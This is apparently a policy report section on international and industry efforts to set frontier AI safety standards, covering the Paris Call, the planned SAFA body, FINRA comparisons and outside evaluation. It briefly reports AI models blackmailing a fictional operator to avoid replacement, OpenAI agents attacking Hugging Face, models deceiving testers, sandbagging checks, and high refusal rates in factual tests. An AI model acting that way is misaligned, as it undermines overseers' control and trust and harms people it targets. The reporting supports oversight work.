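NIST will decide which comments to accept, without a ballot or any duty to reach consensus. This makes the text easy to revise, but it also means a standards body would have to hold its own discussion before adopting it.

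### Britain's plan depends on access

Four days before the American incident practices came out, Britain's AI Security Institute announced work on technical best practice. The prime minister had promised the United Nations in September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute wants to work out new practices with developers and others rather than impose requirements, and these practices "could later inform formal technical standards".

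Companies may speak more openly to a body that cannot punish them, and practices they helped write are more likely to be workable. But the institute depends on these companies for the models it tests. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it has no legal power to demand access. They consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but they think this voluntary arrangement is under threat.

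The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in autumn 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute until a US review was complete. Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list all the models. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement is.

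This matters for standards because a method for testing frontier models becomes outdated if its developers cannot try it on new ones. Britain has less control over access to these models than the United States, but its institute has more staff and money. In May 2026 the British institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million for the year, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

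### What the institutes learned by testing together

The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent claims not found in a text it was given. They chose a model with public weights so that each institute could run the same model.

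The second exercise, in early 2025, produced more specific findings. Nine of the network's members, led by Singapore, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Another language model judged the answers, and people checked them. Both the safeguards and the automatic judge worked better in some languages than in others. The participants concluded that translations have to fit the local culture and that human checkers need clearer instructions.

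A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could therefore overestimate how well they work for much of the world, and might not notice if it relies on an automatic judge. These findings would suit a clause in a standard because they concern testing methods and do not depend on the two models used.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The institutes used public benchmarks and focused on problems with the test methods, since testing agents was still new. They did not set out to measure how dangerous the agents were, and the results provide little evidence of it.

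None of the three exercises shows that ten governments can agree on whether a frontier model is too dangerous. The institutes chose subjects they could discuss openly and mostly used models that anyone could download. Joint work on more sensitive questions has involved two countries, Britain and the United States. Their institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

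### The Seoul commitments

Governments have also tried to influence companies directly through joint declarations. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

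The research organisation METR keeps a list of published frameworks. In December 2025 it named twelve companies, ten of them among the original 16 signatories. Three of those ten, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published theirs before the summit. By METR's count, seven of the 13 signatories that still had to write a framework had done so ten months after the deadline. That is a modest result for a promise that takes little effort to keep, although some of the seven might never have published a framework without it.

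It is harder to tell whether companies keep the more demanding promise, which is not to develop a model whose risk is intolerable. Anthropic's current policy drops its earlier commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, and OpenAI's allows it to weaken its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. Both policies fit poorly with that promise. The companies could answer that they set the thresholds themselves and have not crossed them, and no government or other signatory has the authority to judge that claim.

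The commitments probably had more effect as material for later guidance and law. British government researchers used the resulting documents to describe what a framework should contain. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson) sorts these practices into risk assessment, mitigation and governance. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 later attached legal consequences to much the same idea. A company risked some bad publicity if it ignored its Seoul promise, but it now risks a fine in California if it publishes no framework.

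### The White House accord

The United States took a similar approach on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on super intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

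An external auditor adds a check that the companies' Seoul commitments did not require. But without a standard for frontier models, each auditor may check a company only against that company's own rules, and the six audits will not be comparable. CAISSI and the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could each supply common criteria, if the two do not interfere with each other.

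### The Paris Call

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the broadest of these declarations in content. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers agreed on it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Macron of France held in Paris and by video. The Dutch government published it on Government.nl the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

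Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. "Common technical standards", tools and methods are to support the framework and keep up with the models. The signatories recognise that the network of institutes can help make results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. This may be the most useful promise for standards bodies, which have had little shared evidence about which tests work.

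Another passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities are to oversee compliance with help from independent evaluators. This requires little at present, because few authorities have recognised a detailed standard for frontier models. Once an authority does, a company that has signed will find it awkward to object. The wording lets each country choose its standard, so two countries could recognise different ones.

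Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to have a way of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". On this point the declaration covers more than the EU's AI Act, which largely leaves out models that have not reached the market. The promise to support outside evaluation is weaker, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with developers' existing arrangements, which lets a company continue as before.

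The signatories want to align how they classify incidents and to share timely information about "AI control incidents". The declaration does not define this term, but the American agencies had defined a closely similar one three weeks earlier. Their definition is an obvious candidate, though the United States did not sign the declaration.

Reports disagree about who did sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts ten companies and six countries. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* speaks of seven participating companies. The list that the Dutch government published with the text has nine of each:

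| Signatories | Names |
|---|---|
| Countries | France, United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan, Bahrain, Sierra Leone |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn |

The figure of seven is probably the number of companies at the meeting, since ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that executives of seven companies took part. Stanciuc's tenth company is Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that is not on the Dutch list. It may have joined after the signing, since the declaration remains open to new signatories. Stanciuc leaves Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone out of her count of countries. The safest count for the day of signing is nine countries and nine companies.

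Who did not sign matters more than whether the count is nine or ten. The US Treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Amazon and xAI are also missing from the list. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Several of the other companies on the Paris list do not train frontier models, so their signatures are weak evidence about frontier safety.

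CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc reports. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. The criticism is fair, since a company could release a model that every other signatory considers too dangerous without breaking any clause. But fifty participants could hardly have agreed on a numerical limit in one meeting when the methods to measure it are still in draft. They could more easily have agreed on a date for the repository or the common reporting format, so the lack of one is harder to excuse.

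### Certifying countries instead of companies

A more ambitious proposal is to enforce standards internationally. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than inspect companies or models. It would check whether each country's rules and regulators met a common minimum, and leave national regulators to supervise their own developers.

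The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, does something similar in aviation. It audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports, and leaves aircraft inspections to national authorities. The same division of work in AI would keep model weights and trade secrets away from foreign inspectors, and the international body would examine a few dozen regulators instead of every developer.

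Trager and colleagues proposed enforcement through trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they suggested covering models above 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Llama 3.1 405B, which California does not count as a frontier model, would be at 38 times the proposed threshold.

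Governments have accepted some of the groundwork. In the Paris Call, signatories promise common technical standards and put national authorities in charge of compliance, much as Trager and colleagues envisaged. The network of institutes can compare tests. But no signatory has agreed to let an outside body judge its regulator, and the declaration mentions no trade restrictions. Signatories commit only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with information about incidents. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways.

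The absence of the United States is the largest obstacle. The country has most of the leading developers and much of the control over advanced chips, so a ban on chip exports would have little effect without American participation, and few countries would refuse American software. Its reported request to keep new models from British testers also suggests that it would not welcome outside judgement of its oversight. China would be a difficult member too, but a scheme that excluded it would not address the competition that makes American officials reluctant to accept limits.

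Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let a network of safety institutes pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network is far from having this power, since even its best-resourced member can test a new model only if the developer agrees.

Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on "interoperable" AI security standards, so that each could recognise practices the other had accepted, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They also plan to identify areas for common international standards. If such recognition spread, a developer could pass one assessment and use it in several countries, and a country with weak oversight would have a commercial reason to improve it. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to advance international standards.

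## Industry bodies and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Britain's G20 presidency does not begin until 2027, and agreement among so many governments would take time. The few companies that build frontier models could agree on rules much sooner. Several already share safety information through an industry association, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body.

### Why companies want common rules and are tempted to break them

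If one company discovers a trick that makes its chatbot ignore its safeguards, competitors' models may well have the same weakness, and warning those companies takes little effort. A common test also lets a developer show the same result to every customer and government. A serious accident at one company would hurt the others by reducing trust and prompting hasty laws.

Common rules also let a company be careful without falling behind. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this argument for shared standards on 30 November 2026. They still want competition to continue, partly as a check on concentrated power.

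A hypothetical example shows why such an agreement is hard to keep. Two developers each decide whether to carry out a long round of safety tests, and their profits depend on what both do:

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10 each | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
| A skips the tests | A earns 12, B earns 5 | 7 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company earns 2 more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. A penalty deters skipping them only if its expected cost is greater than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 4. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20, which is more than the cheating company earns. An industry body with weak inspections would therefore need penalties its members could hardly pay.

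Companies that deal with each other for years can punish one that breaks the rules by ceasing to follow them too, but they first have to notice the violation, and they cannot see how thoroughly a competitor tested its model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now argues that only a law can make everyone comply, because any one company can break a voluntary commitment.

### The Frontier Model Forum

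Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as biological risk and outside assessments of models. It also created a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research with several philanthropic funders.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers vulnerabilities, such as a new way around a model's safeguards; threats, such as a group trying to misuse several companies' models; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Vulnerabilities and threats are the easiest to share, because a warning about an attacker reveals little about how a company builds its models. But sharing news of a dangerous new capability can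 also reveal to competitors what is now possible.

Members exchange warnings confidentially, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are or whether they arrive in time. Members also cannot warn each other about problems they have not discovered. In July 2026, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so it could not have warned anyone before then.

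The Forum's reports give companies a common vocabulary and could serve as drafts for a formal standard. But the Forum does not inspect its members' models or certify that they follow its guidance.

### MLCommons and its safety grades

MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, comes closer to testing whether a model meets a common requirement. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The first version had 24,000 English prompts. MLCommons gave half to developers for practice and kept the rest secret for the official test.

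In the official test, MLCommons sends the secret prompts to a system, and a group of language models judges whether each answer breaks the published rules. Most grades depend on how the system compares with a reference made up of small open-weight models:

| Grade | Answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
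| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

With 12,000 prompts, a system can give at most 11 bad answers and still be "excellent". No system reached that grade at launch.

The secret prompts make it harder for a developer to train its model for the test. They also offer some protection against bias from companies that helped design the benchmark and have their own models, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. But the benchmark is voluntary, so a company can keep selling a model graded "poor". The middle grades depend on the reference models, so a grade of "good" does not guarantee a fixed level of safety.

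A bigger limitation for frontier models is that AILuminate only checks whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a single question. The July attack on Hugging Face was a long series of actions, and a model capable of it could still receive a high grade for its answers. AILuminate grades are therefore better evidence about the safety of ordinary chatbots than about the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

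### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both ran the tests through developer APIs, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could observe how the models themselves behaved.

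Anthropic tested for flattery, cooperation with misuse and attempts to avoid shutdown. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more readily helped simulated users with harmful projects, including making drugs and biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who planned to replace them.

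OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, attempts to get around safeguards, false statements and deception. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted attempts to get around safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

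This last result depends heavily on scoring. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 25 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 60 right. The first makes 5 mistakes and the second makes 40, but the second gives 35 more correct answers. A standard would have to specify how many refusals to accept for each mistake avoided.

The exercise did not produce a fair ranking. Each company chose its own tests and had used similar ones while developing its models, and neither knew the other's models as well as its own. OpenAI also found that its automatic graders had misjudged some answers. Many of the scenarios were artificial, so the blackmail rates in them do not predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The results also did not cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which was released before they came out.

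The findings are still more credible than most company test results, because each company published some that favoured its competitor. The exercise also showed that rivals can test each other's models without sharing model weights. However, each company needed the other's permission to run the tests. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of use, though it said access for safety tests would continue. A permanent body could give testers access that does not depend on relations between competitors.

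### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to oversee frontier AI on 14 July 2026. It would be led by the United States, test the most powerful models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026).

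He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and enough computing power for large tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation with American government backing.

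A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting since July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The companies at first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. Accounts differ on why the order stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, while *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) points to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both may be right, since the two executives could have influenced officials.

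李 reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. Altman had already said that the laboratories must create a standards body even without government support. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Google and Anthropic.

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or in early 2027. One website reported in October that SAFA had formally launched, but by early December neither the companies nor a major news outlet had publicly confirmed this, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. Most of what the public knows about its design comes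 from The Information's unnamed sources, and OpenAI has confirmed only the talks.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the working group has discussed having SAFA support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and create qualifications for auditors.

The work on voluntary promises could be the most useful, because many of the promises are vague. If two developers promise to let outsiders test a model "before release", one might allow three weeks and the other a weekend. SAFA could set a minimum period and list the tools testers must have. Auditor qualifications are more urgent, because the signatories of the White House accord may have to choose auditors before SAFA can say who is qualified. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according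 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think CAISI, the government's testing centre (since renamed CAISSI), has too few resources and want SAFA to add tests. A private body could pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, while government testers can more easily use classified information, for example about nuclear weapons. The two could divide the work, but they have not agreed how. Without an agreement, a developer might face the same test twice or wait for a test that neither body runs.

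SAFA's scope is also undecided. It would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. But Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and a voluntary body cannot test a model whose developer refuses. The reported plan also focuses on tests before release, although the model behind most of the July attack was for internal use only. SAFA would have to test models earlier to prevent a similar incident.

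The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include people from both Republican and Democratic administrations. ETV Bharat reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, about becoming chief executive, and contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 also lists the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg, but says the companies had not formally approached everyone on the list.

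Two possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well. Christiano would need clear rules about conflicts of interest, because OpenAI would help fund a body that judges its models. Barnes would need them too if SAFA set the qualifications for outside evaluators such as METR. The body's independence would depend even more on who could dismiss its chief executive and whether a member could cut SAFA's funding after a bad result.

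### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit that gets most of its money from the industry it regulates, as SAFA probably would. But it operates under a federal law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that serve the public to join | Undecided |
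| Rule approval | The SEC has to approve most important rules after public comment | No outside approval announced |
| Inspection | Regular examinations, with power to demand records and testimony | May support or carry out tests |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Public regulator above it | The SEC | None |

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and its rules require more public members than industry members on its board. FINRA submits proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and normally has 45 days to decide, though it can take longer. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. SAFA's members could weaken a test without asking anyone, unless its founding documents require public consultation or outside approval.

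FINRA's examiners visit firms and can demand documents between visits. A firm that refuses can lose its membership, and with it the right to do business with the public. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly because it had misled them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

If SAFA expelled a developer, the developer could continue to sell its models. Expulsion would hurt the developer's reputation, and the developer might lose customers if large buyers or insurers required membership. But if three companies paid equal shares of SAFA's budget, SAFA would lose a third of its income by expelling one, whereas losing one firm's fees barely affects FINRA's income. The founders could reduce this problem by paying several years' contributions in advance.

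If Congress required frontier developers to join SAFA, it would probably also have to put SAFA under a public agency. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, which brokerage firms must join, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body should not hold that much power alone. The companies' first plan, which included federal oversight, was therefore closer to the FINRA model than the current plan is.

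FINRA and its predecessor supervised Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without finding his Ponzi scheme, the largest known, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA said that Madoff had run the fraud through his investment advisory business, over which it had no authority. The SEC did have authority over that business and also missed the fraud. Similarly, an industry body that examined only models close to release could miss problems in models used inside a company.

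### Antitrust

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Companies can usually develop a common test legally, since each still decides what to build and when to sell it. An agreement to delay releases or to stop at a certain level of capability is much riskier, because customers get a worse product or wait longer for a better one. Most of SAFA's reported functions are similar to developing a common test, but Hassabis's idea that the body could slow the industry falls into the riskier category.

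Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. Frontier developers could argue that they are restricting dangerous tests and releases, not prices. That argument is stronger than the engineers' was, but a court might still reject it.

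Using a standards body against a competitor can also lead to antitrust liability. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, tried to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to attend the standards association's meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could not claim immunity from antitrust law by arguing that they were trying to influence legislation. If SAFA's founders wrote a test that open models could not pass, regardless of how dangerous those models were, their developers might bring a similar case.

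A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Amodei has said that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. The Center suggests that a line in the accord saying the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices might serve as that waiver.

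That seems optimistic. The accord shows that the administration approves of the meetings, so federal lawyers may be less likely to challenge them. But the accord is not a law and cannot stop customers, competitors or state governments from suing.

Congress gave standards bodies limited antitrust protection in 2004. If a body notifies the authorities, a court must weigh the benefits of its standards work as well as the harm to competition, and the body pays at most the actual damages instead of three times that amount. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. SAFA could adopt these, but a body of only three companies would not meet the requirements. The law also protects only the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages themselves. FINRA has stronger protection because the SEC supervises its rules.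 Losing a government partner therefore weakened the companies' plan and increased its legal risk.

### Cartel or safety measure?

Some critics think the plan's main effect would be to protect the companies behind it. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the dispute is over who writes the guardrails, "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with the three companies, so it has an obvious interest in this argument. But Gomez points to a real weakness of the plan, which is that nobody outside the working group has a confirmed role in writing SAFA's rules.

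Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs, according to AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage*. The post makes the same accusation. Ferguson's view matters because the FTC enforces competition law.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's proposals for legislation because of their costs. He wrote that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small models that businesses customise, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A hypothetical $5 million assessment would equal 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 25% for a start-up with revenue of $20 million.

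SAFA intends to evaluate only models that reach a certain capability, so the objection is weaker than it would be against a rule that covers every model. A bank's customised chatbot would probably fall well below that threshold. A start-up that trains a dangerous model is a harder case. Its size should not exempt it from the tests, but the larger members could pay for them, or the fee could depend on revenue.

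Developers of open-weight models have a different problem because, once they publish the weights, they cannot monitor users, block an attacker or withdraw the model, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. A standard that required monitoring after release would therefore rule out open models entirely. SAFA could instead require a result, for example that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons even after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. This requirement might be hard for open models to meet, but any that failed would do so because they were dangerous, regardless of who made them.

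Some people familiar with SAFA's plans share the worry that it could make it hard for open-model developers to help write the standards, 李 reports. Giving outsiders seats on the board, publishing drafts and allowing appeals would help. These steps would slow SAFA down somewhat, but they would also make it harder to argue that SAFA is a cartel.

### Speed, expertise and public regulation

The main arguments for an industry body are speed and expertise. The companies employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and they see new models first. SAFA could revise a test within weeks, while an ISO project may take three years. Industry funding could also pay for large tests that a government centre with a budget of about $10 million cannot afford. If a test proved useful, the government centre or a standards committee could adopt it later.

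This is a good argument for letting companies help write tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide what happens when a model fails one. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the White House's voluntary approach "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. Defenders of SAFA cite the same speed as a reason not to wait for Congress.

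SAFA could also displace public regulation by giving politicians a reason to do nothing. According to 李, one person who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by creating a new institution, and that this does not necessarily solve the problem. The danger would be greatest if Congress abolished state laws and relied on an industry body instead. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but SAFA has no comparable power.

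Not all of the companies' proposals point in that direction. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 for a federal framework that would write several state laws into federal law and override the states, with a stronger CAISI as the main government institution. Such a law could preserve much of what the states now require, but the states could no longer go further. Amodei's latest essay calls for mandatory audits and authorities with the power to block a model, which goes well beyond what SAFA's planners have described.

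Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a clearer division of roles, in which a federal regulator would set the standards using industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The standards could never fall below a level already set, which would stop companies from lobbying for weaker ones after a change of government. If a threat developed too quickly for the existing standards, the government could intervene under an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. An industry body could still propose and revise tests, but the regulator would decide which ones to accept.

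No such regulator exists in the United States, and Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. For now, the realistic alternative to SAFA is for each company to keep applying its own rules. Even a weak common body would probably improve on that if it published its members' test results, including the bad ones. Its charter could also let a future federal regulator approve its rules and overrule its decisions, as the SEC does with FINRA.

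## How independent researchers take part

An industry body such as SAFA would depend on its members for models, money and much of its evidence. Independent researchers at universities, non-profits and small firms have begun to check that evidence. They have drafted rules for the European Union, tested models before release, investigated an incident inside OpenAI and summarised the science for governments. When their work concerns one company, that company usually decides what they may see.

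### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 outside experts to lead four working groups drafting the general-purpose AI Code. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who had researched AI standards and frontier regulation.

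About a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including developers, industry associations, campaign groups, academics and copyright holders. They attended online meetings and commented on drafts published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The chairs then decided what to change, and finished about ten weeks after the deadline of 2 May 2025. Nobody voted, so no participant could block the text, but unlike in an ISO committee, participants had no right to a reply to each comment.

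Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained in April 2025 that the developers had privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants joined large online sessions where they could submit short questions and vote for other people's. The AI Act itself lets the AI Office invite all model providers to help draw up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process".

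The critics could point to an important change in the third draft, which moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Lobbying might have caused this, or the chairs might have decided that discrimination has little to do with a model's most advanced capabilities. The chairs needed to consult the developers, who know best whether a measure is workable, but full minutes of the workshops would have let other participants answer the developers' arguments.

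### Testing a model before release

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 is a well-documented example of outside testing. METR had access for about four weeks before release and could read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which ordinary users see only in summary. It measured how long a task the model could complete and looked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Because tests cannot show how a developer trained a model, METR also asked OpenAI to confirm a list of facts about its training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. That conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR could not verify.

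METR took no payment, but it had seen confidential information, so OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of its report. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not accepted it for any other report. Access to confidential information about a model can therefore limit what an evaluator is free to publish.

METR also reviews the risk assessments that developers write themselves. For its review of one Anthropic report, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) found in May that the section on models that automate research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a company's reasoning, though it doesn't show that they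 changed a decision about a model.

In 2025, Apollo Research, a British evaluator, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model deceived its testers too often. The advice was not binding. Anthropic released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed the problem.

These arrangements vary so much that their results are hard to compare. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited time, information and access to models. The EU's Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe levels of access.

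The amount of data matters because the most worrying behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, an evaluator who sees 1,000 independent runs has less than a 10% chance of finding an example. About 30,000 runs would raise the chance to 95%. Few outsiders can generate that many long runs, so most need the developer's records.

### Six days at OpenAI

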